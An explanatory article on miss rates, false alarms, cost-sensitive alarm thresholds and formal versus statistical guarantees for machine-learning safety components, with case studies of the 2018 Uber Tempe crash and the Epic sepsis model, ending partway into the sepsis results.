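# False negatives, false positives and the case for formal guarantees in safety-critical machine learning

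## Two kinds of error and what an accuracy figure hides

A safety-critical system is one whose failure could kill people, destroy property or damage the environment. *Safety Critical Systems* (Knight, 2002) gives software engineers a similar definition, with medical devices, aircraft flight control, weapons and nuclear systems as examples. Many such systems now include a part built with machine learning rather than programmed by hand. Engineers collect past cases, label each one with the right answer, and let an optimisation procedure adjust the numbers inside a model until its outputs match the labels. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for using machine learning where safety is at stake: nobody can write the function by hand, and a model can do well on cases outside the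 data it learned from. Picking out a pedestrian in a camera image is one such function.

Under the July 2026 version of the EU's AI Act, available on EUR-Lex, a component is a safety component if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control is excluded unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The criterion about failure matters because a component can do harm by acting when it shouldn't as well as by failing to act. An automatic brake is dangerous if it fails to react to a child, and also if it locks the wheels at motorway speed because of a plastic bag.

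### From a score to an alarm

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, here "hazard" and "no hazard". It usually outputs a score, such as a number between 0 and 1, and the people who deploy it choose a threshold. The system raises an alarm only when the score is above that threshold. An alarm is called a *positive*, whether or not a hazard is present.

An alarm decision has four possible outcomes. If a hazard is present and the system raises an alarm, the outcome is a true positive (TP). If a hazard is present and the system stays silent, that is a false negative (FN), or miss. An alarm with no hazard behind it is a false positive (FP), or false alarm, and silence when there is no hazard is a true negative (TN). Counting the outcomes over many cases gives the rates that engineers work with:

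$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{FN}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

The miss rate is the share of real hazards that the system misses. Machine-learning papers more often report recall, which is one minus the miss rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alarm, while precision is the share of alarms that are real. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. The base rate is the share of all the cases the system processes in which the hazard is present.

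Papers calculate these error rates with different denominators, which are easy to mix up. *Generalized Adaptive Boosting and the Geometry of Mistakes* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory of learning that treats false negatives and false positives separately, but it defines false-negative error as a share of all cases, not of hazards. If one case in a thousand contains a hazard, a system that misses every hazard has a false-negative error of 0.001 by this definition and a miss rate of 100%.

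Raising the threshold can only remove alarms. Some of the removed alarms were false and, usually, some were real. As Google describes in its teaching material on classification, false positives therefore tend to fall and false negatives tend to rise as the threshold goes up. A trained model has no definite miss rate until someone sets the threshold. Lowering both error rates together requires a better model or better data.

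### One hazard in a thousand

In a hypothetical set of 100,000 cases, 100 contain a hazard. System A never raises an alarm. System B catches 95 of the hazards and raises 1,998 false alarms.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 0 | 95 |
| False negatives (misses) | 100 | 5 |
| False positives (false alarms) | 0 | 1,998 |
| True negatives | 99,900 | 97,902 |
| Accuracy | 99.9% | 98.0% |
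| Miss rate | 100% | 5% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 2% |
| Precision | undefined | about 4.5% |

On accuracy, A comes first. It makes 100 errors and B makes 2,003. This is the usual result with a rare hazard and does not depend on a careful choice of numbers. A system that never alarms is wrong only when a hazard is present, so its accuracy is one minus the base rate, and that approaches 100% as the hazard gets rarer. For B to overtake it, the hazards that B catches must outnumber the false alarms that B raises. Writing $p$ for the base rate, $m$ for the miss rate and $f$ for the false-alarm rate, the condition is

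$$p(1-m) > (1-p)f$$

which is the same as requiring that more than half of B's alarms be real. B would have to go from 1,998 false alarms to fewer than 95, a false-alarm rate below 0.1%, before its accuracy exceeded that of an unplugged box. The seriousness of the hazard appears nowhere in this condition. Accuracy gives a miss and a false alarm equal weight, and which system is better to own depends on what each error really costs.

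*Tree Boosting Methods for Balanced and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) describes two toy classifiers that both have a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.50. Their accuracies are 0.67 and 0.90, and the difference comes entirely from the larger proportion of harmless cases in the second dataset.

Precision depends on the base rate too, though in the opposite direction. In the notation above, the formula in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) is

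$$\text{precision} = \frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m) + (1-p)f}$$

B misses 5% of hazards and raises false alarms on 2% of harmless cases. At the same threshold, its precision is 98% if half of all cases are hazards, 32% if one in a hundred is, 4.5% at one in a thousand and about 0.5% at one in ten thousand. Developers who test B on equal numbers of hazards and harmless cases will therefore find nearly every alarm correct, even if hazards are so rare in use that nearly every alarm is false. The same paper calls precision the metric that exposes a model with 99% accuracy and no detections, but this isn't quite right if the model never raises an alarm, because precision is then undefined. Recall does expose such a model, because its recall is zero.

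Real datasets show the same problem in a milder form. In *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026) trained random forests (models that pool many decision trees) on public datasets, holding out a different fifth of the data for testing each time. On a bank's marketing records, the average accuracy was 0.90, but the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four counts and is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, was 0.45. Accuracy is a much worse guide when the hazard is rare, but their breast-tumour results are in some ways more worrying because they show that accuracy can hide misses even when the hazard is common. The published rates imply that over a third of the tumours were malignant. Accuracy was 0.965, yet the model missed about 5% of the malignant cases, and 7% in one of the five rounds.

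Other summary figures are less misleading. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless cases that raise no alarm, is 50% for A and 96.5% for B, which ranks them sensibly. But 96.5% still sounds excellent, even though B's operators would be dealing with 21 false alarms for each hazard it caught. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which concerns the detection of early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus (an altered lining of the gullet), warns that a model with a low false-alarm rate can still produce a prohibitive number of false alarms when it is used on patients at the real base rate.

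Researchers also use summary measures that cover every possible threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen hazard gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case, so it does not depend on the base rate. Average precision combines the precision at different levels of recall and therefore changes with the base rate. Researchers disagree about which to prefer for rare hazards. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026) is a study of a heart disorder with 471 negative examples for each positive one. It selects its models by average precision as the more demanding measure at that ratio, but cautions that its values are not comparable between datasets with different base rates. The Barrett's paper cites a 2024 analysis by McDermott and colleagues that argues against any general preference.

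The dispute matters less for a safety-critical system, because the system will run at one threshold. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) cites an example from privacy research, where attackers try to determine whether a record was in a model's training data. Such attacks can score well on average accuracy yet identify no records at a realistic threshold. A safety engineer needs the miss rate and the false-alarm rate at the threshold in use, along with the base rate.

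### What the scores mean, and whether they last

Choosing a threshold sensibly requires knowing what a score means. A model is *calibrated* if its scores behave like probabilities: of all the cases with a score of 0.8, about 80% turn out to be hazards. Accuracy is no guide to this, since it depends only on which side of the threshold each score falls. Liu and colleagues compared a single decision tree with a random forest on a dataset of car evaluations. The tree was slightly more accurate, at 0.917 against 0.904. They then computed log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the right answer, averaged over the cases. Lower is better, and the tree scored 3.00 against 0.335 for the forest. When the tree was wrong, it was wrong with near-certainty. (Log loss also reflects how well a model separates the cases, so it is an indirect measure of calibration. But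 with accuracies this close, overconfidence is much the likeliest explanation for a ninefold gap.)

All of these figures describe the cases they were measured on. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and those it handles in use, caused, for example, by a new camera, the first winter or a hospital with older patients. Liu and colleagues list it, along with leaks of test information into training, as a reason models with excellent offline results fail after deployment. If only the base rate shifts, and hazards and harmless cases each look the way they did before, precision changes but the miss rate and the false-alarm rate hold steady. If the hazards look different, the miss rate can change as well, and the old test data will not show it.

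### An average, a statistical guarantee and a proof

Suppose B's developers have to convince a regulator that B rarely misses a hazard. The easiest evidence to offer is B's average miss rate in the test, where it missed 5 hazards out of 100. Reporting that result requires assuming little more than that the labels are correct, but using it to predict how often B will miss new hazards requires much stronger assumptions.

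Bensalem and colleagues write down what such a forecast would be about. They give each input $x$ that the system may meet a probability $O(x)$, which they call the operational profile. The error in use is then

$$G = \sum_x \mathbf{1}\{N(x) \neq f(x)\} \times O(x)$$

where $N(x)$ is the system's verdict, $f(x)$ is the truth, and the bracketed term is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. They equate $G$ with the probability of failure on demand, a reliability measure in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508. This ought to give a safety engineer pause. If the 100,000 cases are representative, $G$ is 0.001 for system A and 0.02 for system B, so the unplugged box comes out twenty times as reliable. A lot hangs on what counts as a demand. If only the hazards count, A fails on 100% of demands and B on 5%.

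A *statistical guarantee* is a bound on an error rate that follows from sampled data and stated assumptions about the sampling. From the same 5 misses in 100 hazards, a binomial calculation gives an upper bound of about 10.2% on B's true miss rate, with 95% confidence. The bound covers untested future hazards, but it assumes that the test hazards were independent random draws from the ones B will meet, and distribution shift breaks that assumption. It also bounds only the average miss rate, so B could still miss every hazard of some uncommon type. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), the record of a meeting of researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that the assumed input distributions may not hold in practice and that rare events can be missed.

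A *proof*, or formal verification, is a mathematical demonstration that a property holds for every input in a stated set, not just a sample. One common property is local robustness: if B raises an alarm on a certain image, it also raises an alarm on every image that differs from it by at most a small amount per pixel. The workshop report also mentions ACAS Xu, a family of neural networks for preventing mid-air collisions between unmanned and other aircraft. Researchers check whether these networks satisfy required relations between inputs and outputs.

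Such a proof covers every input in its set, including those no tester would think of. It assumes that the inputs in use fall within that set, that the network on board is the one in the proof, and that the *specification*, the exact statement of the property, captures what people care about. The last assumption is hard to meet in perception, because nobody has a formula in pixel values for "there is a pedestrian here". Bensalem and colleagues also point out that existing methods for checking local robustness can handle only a limited number of neurons or varying input dimensions, which is one reason they give for pursuing statistical guarantees instead.

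To be useful, a guarantee for a hazard detector must cover misses or false alarms separately, at the threshold in use. A stronger kind of claim about the wrong quantity does not help. System A is perfectly robust around every image because its output never changes, and the proof would take one line. A statistical bound on its total error would be close to 0.1%.

Guarantees also require data, computation and restrictive assumptions, and participants at the workshop worried that designing against exaggerated worst cases could make systems overcautious and therefore less safe. Many classifiers, such as spam filters, work well enough without a guarantee. When one kind of error does more harm than the other, when does that difference call for a guarantee and not just better average performance?

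## How unequal costs set the alarm threshold

Unequal costs affect the alarm threshold before anyone needs a formal guarantee. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) explains how, with an argument of only a few lines.

Write $q$ for the probability that a hazard is present, given everything the system has observed about a case. A miss costs $C_{FN}$, a false alarm costs $C_{FP}$, and correct verdicts cost nothing for now. Staying silent has an expected cost of $q\,C_{FN}$, since silence does harm only when a hazard is there. Raising an alarm has an expected cost of $(1-q)\,C_{FP}$. The alarm is the cheaper choice when $(1-q)\,C_{FP} < q\,C_{FN}$, which rearranges to

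$$q > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}} = \frac{1}{1+r}, \qquad r = \frac{C_{FN}}{C_{FP}}$$

Here $r$ is the *cost ratio*, the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. If both errors cost the same, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss costs ten times as much, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09, and if it costs a thousand times as much, the threshold is about 0.001. At that last threshold, the system should raise an alarm even when a case is 99.8% likely to be harmless. Elkan says the essence of the subject is that it can be optimal to act as if the less probable thing were true. His example is a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely genuine.

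The base rate does not appear in the formula because $q$ already includes it. The same blurry shape on a camera image is less likely to be a pedestrian on a motorway than outside a school.

Correct verdicts also have costs, since an emergency stop for a real pedestrian may come too late to prevent all injury. Babii, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Binary Choice with Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment*, give the general version of the formula, which uses *net* costs: the cost of each error minus the cost of the right verdict in the same situation. Suppose a miss costs as much as 1,000 false alarms, but a correct alarm still leaves harm equal to 900 false alarms because the car cannot stop in time. The net cost of a miss is then 100 false alarms, and the threshold rises from 0.001 to about 0.01. The less harm an alarm can prevent, the higher its threshold should be, even when the accident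 is severe.

Babii and colleagues also let the costs vary from case to case, as Elkan does with card fraud, where a miss costs the bank the amount of the payment. The threshold then varies too. In a car, it should fall as speed rises, unless the danger of needless braking rises just as quickly.

### The price of running A and B

System A from the previous section never raised an alarm and missed all 100 hazards in 100,000 cases. System B missed 5 and raised 1,998 false alarms. If each false alarm has a cost of 1 and each missed hazard a cost of $r$, the total cost is $100r$ for A and $5r + 1{,}998$ for B. The table adds a system that raises an alarm on every case.

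| Cost ratio | Threshold | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of constant alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 100 | 2,003 | 99,900 |
| 10 | about 0.09 | 1,000 | 2,048 | 99,900 |
| 1,000 | about 0.001 | 100,000 | 6,998 | 99,900 |

A and B cost the same at $r = 1{,}998/95$, which is about 21. Below that ratio the unplugged box is the better buy, and above it B is. The match with B's 21 false alarms per hazard caught is no accident, because B is worth running only if catching one hazard is worth the false alarms that come with it. In terms of the base rate $p$, miss rate $m$ and false-alarm rate $f$, B beats silence when

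$$r > \frac{(1-p)f}{p(1-m)}$$

If hazards become ten times rarer and B's error rates stay the same, the break-even ratio rises to about 210. Setting $r = 1$ gives the earlier condition for B to be more accurate.

A second crossing occurs much further up, where a miss is about 19,600 times as harmful as a false alarm. Above that ratio, constant alarm, which for an automatic brake means a car that never moves, does less total harm than B.

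At a cost ratio of 10, B's owners should try raising its threshold before they unplug it. The 1,998 false alarms came from a single threshold setting, and at a higher one B might raise a tenth as many and still catch most of the hazards.

### Weighting errors or moving the threshold

Developers can apply the cost ratio during training or when setting the threshold. They can weight the training errors so that a missed hazard counts $r$ times as much as a false alarm, and leave the threshold at 0.5. Or they can train the model normally to estimate probabilities and then move the threshold to $1/(1+r)$. Doing both applies the ratio twice, so with $r = 10$ the system behaves as though a missed hazard counted 100 times as much as a false alarm.

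In theory the two methods are interchangeable. Elkan proved that moving the threshold from $t_0$ to $t$ is equivalent to multiplying the number of harmless training examples by

$$\frac{t}{1-t}\cdot\frac{1-t_0}{t_0}$$

which is simply $1/r$ if $t_0$ is 0.5 and $t$ is the cost-minimising threshold. But he went on to argue that rebalancing the data has little effect on what standard Bayesian classifiers and decision trees learn. His advice was to train on the data as they are and apply the costs afterwards.

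In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of giving some classes more weight than others in modern neural networks. They used chest X-rays showing disease and the CIFAR benchmarks, which are collections of small photographs of animals and objects. In the main experiments, one class, such as pneumonia, counted 99 times as much as any other. The researchers trained some networks with those weights. They trained others without them and adjusted the predictions afterwards with a formula. They repeated each procedure five times and compared the weighted loss on test images, which weighted training is supposed to minimise.

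Training without weights and adjusting afterwards gave a lower average weighted loss in every application. The loss fell by about 7% for pneumonia (from 0.805 to 0.749), 27% for cats in CIFAR-10 and 1.4% for infiltration, a cloudiness in the lung. The benefit for decisions was smaller. A score that applies the same weights to correct classifications rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia, but did not change for infiltration or for an enlarged heart. The figures come from whichever stage of training did best on the test images, so they slightly overstate the performance of both methods.

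Autor and colleagues' explanation is that heavy weights leave less to gain from learning. With two classes and a weight of 99 on pneumonia, the output that minimises the loss for an image with a true probability $q$ is $99q/(1+98q)$. An image with a 10% chance of pneumonia should get 0.92, and an image with a 50% chance should get 0.99. Telling those two images apart barely changes the loss, so training does little to teach the network the difference. Their analysis allows for exceptions, since the weights increase the value of learning at extreme probabilities. Weighted training still clearly beat unweighted networks with unadjusted predictions, which ignore the costs altogether and did worse than either method.

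Babii and colleagues prove that weighting the errors in training leads to valid decisions for several common methods, including logistic regression and deep networks. Weighting should also help in practice when a model is too simple to get the probabilities right everywhere, because the weights influence where it gets them wrong.

Logistic regression, one of the simplest predictive models, turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (Ferzana, 2026) used it to predict whether a simulated robot would run into trouble in the next five seconds. Across 2,000 runs, straying from the path cost 1 unit, coming within 0.8 metres of an obstacle cost 5 and a collision cost 25. Weighting the training examples by these costs raised recall on high-severity events from 0.851 to 0.985, but also raised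 the false-alarm rate.

| Method | High-severity recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for class balance only | 0.851 | 0.143 |
| Moved threshold | 0.918 | 0.237 |
| Weights for severity | 0.985 | 0.333 |
| Weights for severity, speed, distance and sensor quality | 0.998 | 0.499 |

Each gain in recall comes with more false alarms, as it would if the threshold were simply lowered. To separate the two effects, Ferzana compared the last two methods at the same false-alarm rate of about 0.333, and the difference in recall shrank to 0.986 against 0.984. That comparison left out the moved threshold, so it doesn't show whether severity weights do anything that a lower threshold would not. The AUROC for all failures fell from 0.943 to 0.934 when severity weights were added. The label "high severity" also overstates the failures, because the main simulation produced only near-misses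 and no collisions.

The false alarms would also be a greater burden than the published precision of 0.69 suggests, because Ferzana discarded many harmless cases before testing. At the simulator's base rate of about 8% of time windows, the same error rates give a precision of about 0.20.

Changing the model reduced the cost of missed failures more than changing the weights did. XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, reached a high-severity recall of 0.998 without severity weights. Its missed failures had a total cost of 24 units, compared with 313 for logistic regression with severity weights.

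### When a threshold has nothing to separate

Moving a threshold works only if the scores near the new setting separate real hazards from harmless cases. A change that improves accuracy can destroy that separation. *Reasoning's Razor* compares language models that label text "safe" or "unsafe" directly with models that write out their reasoning first.

Reasoning usually improved accuracy. A version of Llama-3-8B trained for the task was right 80.6% of the time with reasoning, but it raised false alarms on 15.3% of harmless texts. When the researchers raised the threshold until no more than 1% of harmless texts triggered an alarm, its recall fell to 13.8%. Without reasoning, recall at the same false-alarm rate was 40.0%.

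As the model wrote out its reasoning, its estimate of whether a text was unsafe tended to drift towards 0 or 1, even when it was wrong. The score for one harmless text rose from 0.09 to 0.99. A threshold high enough to exclude that false alarm would also exclude real hazards with similar scores. When the model answered directly, more scores stayed in the middle, where a threshold can help separate harmless texts from unsafe ones.

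The pattern has exceptions. In a related task, models have to spot answers that a source document does not support. On a set of questions about Covid-19, again at a false alarm rate of 1%, the model QwQ-32B had a recall of 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without. Averaging its scores from the two modes raised recall to 79.2%.

### What the rule takes for granted

The threshold $1/(1+r)$ applies to probabilities, so a score that only ranks cases correctly is not enough. Naive Bayes classifiers, for example, tend to rank cases correctly but give scores far too close to 0 or 1. For these, Elkan recommends choosing the threshold by testing different values on data.

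Even a calibrated model goes wrong if its training data had a different base rate. If nothing else has shifted, a second theorem of Elkan's gives the correction. It is easiest to write with odds, where a probability $q$ becomes $q/(1-q)$:

$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{p'/(1-p')}{p/(1-p)}$$

The primes mark the values in use. Suppose the developers trained on equal numbers of hazards and harmless cases, but in use only one case in a thousand is a hazard. A score of 0.5 then means a probability of 0.001. With a cost ratio of 1,000, that is almost exactly the right alarm threshold. Setting the threshold at 0.001 on the raw score, without the correction, would trigger alarms for nearly every case.

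Low thresholds are also hard to check. Suppose engineers collect 10,000 cases with scores close to 0.001 and find 10 hazards among them. The observed rate matches the scores, but the 95% confidence interval for the true probability runs from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. Some of those cases may belong on the other side of the threshold, and finding out would take far more data.

Babii and colleagues point out that the decision-maker sets the costs, through a value judgement or a cost-benefit analysis, and that they are not typically estimated from the data. Ferzana describes the 1:5:25 costs for the robot as engineering judgement. Relying on judgement is tolerable if the result isn't sensitive to the exact costs, and high-severity recall was still 0.960 with costs of 1:2:5.

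When a miss can kill someone, the threshold depends heavily on the value assigned to a life. At high cost ratios, doubling that value roughly halves the threshold. If a death costs $10 million and a needless stop costs $100, the ratio is 100,000 and constant alarm beats B by a wide margin. Most people would conclude that something is wrong with the inputs. One possible error is the assumption that every false alarm costs the same, however many came before it, since people stop responding to a system that is usually wrong. But the formula doesn't show which input to change, and a designer can get almost any threshold by adjusting a price that nobody can check.

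### Not all misses are alike

The formula also assigns the same cost to every miss, but in air traffic control some misses are more harmful than others. Controllers give pilots instructions by radio, pilots read them back, and researchers are testing whether language models can extract the content reliably. In *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control*, Chang, Guleria and colleagues (2026) had five tower controllers in Beijing rate the harm from losing each kind of detail. A callsign, which identifies the aircraft, got a weight of 1.00, and a greeting got 0.05. The researchers then tested models on 1,000 transcribed messages from Singapore's Changi airport. The model that most often got the action and every critical detail right did so in 42% of messages. It scored 0.77 on F1, a standard measure that combines precision and recall.

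Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, collected ratings from 40 controllers in three countries and also changed how the weights enter the score. In a weighted average, a model can make up for a wrong altitude by getting several minor details right. To prevent this, they used a geometric mean. If $w_i$ is the weight of a detail and $m_i$ is 1 when the model gets it right and 0 otherwise, the score for an instruction is

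$$\exp\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i \log(\epsilon + m_i)}{\sum_i w_i}\right), \qquad \epsilon = 0.00001$$

In one example, a model mistakes flight level 240 for 250. This error gets a weighted average of 0.68 and a geometric score of 0.02. Naming the wrong controller to contact, which is less dangerous, gets a weighted average of 0.92 and a geometric score of 0.39.

OpenAI's gpt-5.4 scored 0.737 on F1 and 0.541 on the geometric score. That gap is weaker evidence of hidden danger than it looks, because an error lowers a geometric mean more than an ordinary average. With the same weights in an ordinary average, the model scored 0.774, which is higher than its F1. The better argument for the geometric score is that, across 200 outputs, its correlation with the controllers' ratings of acceptability was 0.68, against 0.44 for F1.

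A second test in the same study needs no special formula. Models had to judge whether a pilot's readback was correct and, if not, how dangerous the error was. On the first question gpt-4o-mini and qwen-plus were almost level, with accuracies of 79.4% and 77.8%. But gpt-4o-mini rated the danger too low in 45.9% of cases, and qwen-plus in 4.9%. (The test set has equal numbers of each type of readback, so these aren't rates for live traffic.)

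The researchers trained the same small model, Qwen3-8B, with and without extra weight on critical details, and the weights raised its geometric score from 0.515 to 0.686. They did not adjust the unweighted model's outputs after training, so the result doesn't contradict Autor and colleagues. But it suggests that weights can help when the output is a set of details, some far more important than others, and there is no single threshold to move.

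For an alarm, the expected-cost argument extends easily to several kinds of hazard. If $q_k$ is the probability of hazard $k$ and a miss of that kind costs $C_k$, the system should raise an alarm when

$$\sum_k q_k\,C_k > q_0\,C_{FP}$$

where $q_0$ is the probability that there is no hazard. A 1% chance of a pedestrian can then outweigh a 20% chance of a traffic cone. The catch is that the system now needs a calibrated probability and a price for every kind of hazard.

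### From a price to a limit

Many designers avoid the price by setting a limit. They decide on the highest miss rate they will accept, $\alpha$, and then look for the threshold $t$ with the fewest false alarms:

$$\text{minimise } f(t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad m(t) \leq \alpha$$

The best threshold is the highest one that keeps the miss rate within the limit. *Reasoning's Razor* notes that researchers who build detectors for unfamiliar inputs already report results this way, giving the false-alarm rate at 95% recall.

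A limit on the rate of missed hazards is easier to state in a regulation and to audit than the price of a death. It doesn't require calibrated scores, only scores that rank the cases correctly. Each kind of hazard can also have its own limit, with a stricter one for pedestrians than for cones.

But a limit on misses implies a ratio between the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm, even if nobody states it. With calibrated scores, a threshold of $t$ minimises cost when that ratio is $(1-t)/t$. If a 5% limit on misses puts the threshold at 0.002, the designers are acting as if a miss were 499 times as costly as a false alarm. Calculating this ratio is a useful check on a limit that somebody picked because it was a round number.

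The two approaches also diverge when the base rate changes. If hazards become ten times rarer but look the same, the miss rate holds steady, so a designer working to a miss-rate limit leaves the threshold alone. A designer minimising expected cost would raise the threshold on the raw score, because each alarm is now less likely to be real. Keeping the threshold fixed is reassuring if nobody knows the base rate, but it implicitly gives a miss ten times as much weight as before, without anyone having decided that it should.

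A limit on missed collisions can force a designer to accept many false alarms. Ferzana ran an extra simulation in which 108 of 600 runs ended in a collision. The most cautious method flagged 98.4% of the data windows that preceded a collision, but also 80% of the harmless ones. A designer who insisted on missing fewer than 2% of collisions would have had to accept that false alarm rate or find a better model.

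Setting a limit also does not ensure that the system meets it. B appears to pass at 5% in testing, but its true miss rate could be as high as about 10%. Some statistical procedures set the threshold so that the limit holds with a stated confidence, under assumptions about the data.

The value of that extra assurance depends on how much an error in the estimated miss rate would raise the total cost. Suppose B's true miss rate is 10%, so that it misses 10 hazards in 100,000 cases instead of 5. At a cost ratio of 10, its total cost rises only slightly, from 2,048 to 2,098. At a ratio of 1,000, it rises from 6,998 to 11,998. Unequal costs alone justify only a different threshold. They make a guarantee valuable only when they multiply an error in the miss rate that the designers can't rule out any other way.

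The case for a formal guarantee is strongest when a miss is very harmful, rare and irreversible, and the miss rate is hard to estimate. Missing a card fraud may cost a bank far more than wrongly refusing a payment, but the bank has little need of a proof. Frauds are common enough to count, the bank can refund the customer, and it can move the threshold this month if last month's losses were too high. For a detector that must notice a child on an unlit road, the event is rare, so test data contain few examples, and the children in them may not resemble the ones the car will meet. A miss is irreversible, so the detector's makers cannot responsibly learn the miss rate by waiting for accidents. If they had tens of thousands of representative examples, ordinary testing could be enough, even for a fatal error.

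## How false alarms lead to missed hazards

A detector with a very low threshold misses fewer hazards but raises many false alarms. Many people would accept this because missing a child on an unlit road is so much worse than braking for a shadow. But an alarm prevents harm only if a person or another piece of software acts on it, and a large number of false alarms changes how they act.

### The braking delay in Tempe

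On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself along a mapped route while an employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

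| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification | Predicted movement and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No predicted path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and moving along the next lane |
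| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

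The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away and gentle braking, at less than 2 m/s², would have stopped it in time. But whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded its record of where she had been. It then predicted her path from the new category, assuming that a vehicle or a bicycle in a traffic lane would probably follow the lane and that an unknown object would stay still. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's developers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

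The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s², or for braking force to build up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second, a pause they called "action suppression". During that second it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber told the investigators that it had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason.

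That concern was reasonable. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, so one needless emergency stop in every hundred trips would have meant 500 of them. Uber's records for the previous 18 months listed 37 crashes and incidents with the software in control, and in 25 of them another vehicle had run into the back of the test car. (The NTSB did not attribute those collisions to needless braking, but they show what a needless emergency stop risks.)

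The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the one-second suppression of braking began. Braking at a constant 7 m/s² from that point would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and at 5 m/s³ it takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². With that limit in force, the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph even without the delay. The designers had included both the delay and the limit to prevent needless braking, and removing only one would have achieved little.

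They had also added a third restriction. When the suppression ended, the software checked whether the braking it was allowed to use could still prevent the collision. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking as hard as it could to make the impact less severe. The NTSB found that this restriction increased the risk of testing on public roads.

All three restrictions relied on the operator, but the car gave her no signal when the suppression began and alerted her only 0.2 seconds before impact. She had been looking down towards the centre console, where she kept her phone, for five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor safety risk assessment as a contributing factor. It found that her distraction was a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the tendency of people to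 stop watching a machine that seems to work without them. Suppressing alarms can make this worse, because an operator who rarely has to intervene has less reason to stay alert.

The Volvo's factory-fitted collision avoidance system might have prevented the death. Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands, not because of false alarms. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates how well the system would have performed.

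After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when the classification changed, and to brake as hard as permitted even when it could only soften an impact. The company told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, Fortune (2019) reported. That is Uber's own estimate, but the order of events supports the idea that better tracking would have allowed earlier braking, since poor tracking used up 4.4 seconds before suppression used up another second. A lower alarm threshold would have made the car brake more often in response to perception errors, giving Uber's engineers even more reason to suppress its reactions.

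### Eight patients for every case of sepsis

In hospitals, doctors and nurses who receive too many false alarms start to respond slowly or not at all, which is known as *alarm fatigue*.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and early treatment matters. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis from their record. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted the model when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. An external validation checks a model on patients whose data the developer did not use. The researchers compared the model's past scores with what had happened to the patients.

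The study covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or about 7%. The following results are for an alert threshold score of 6.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

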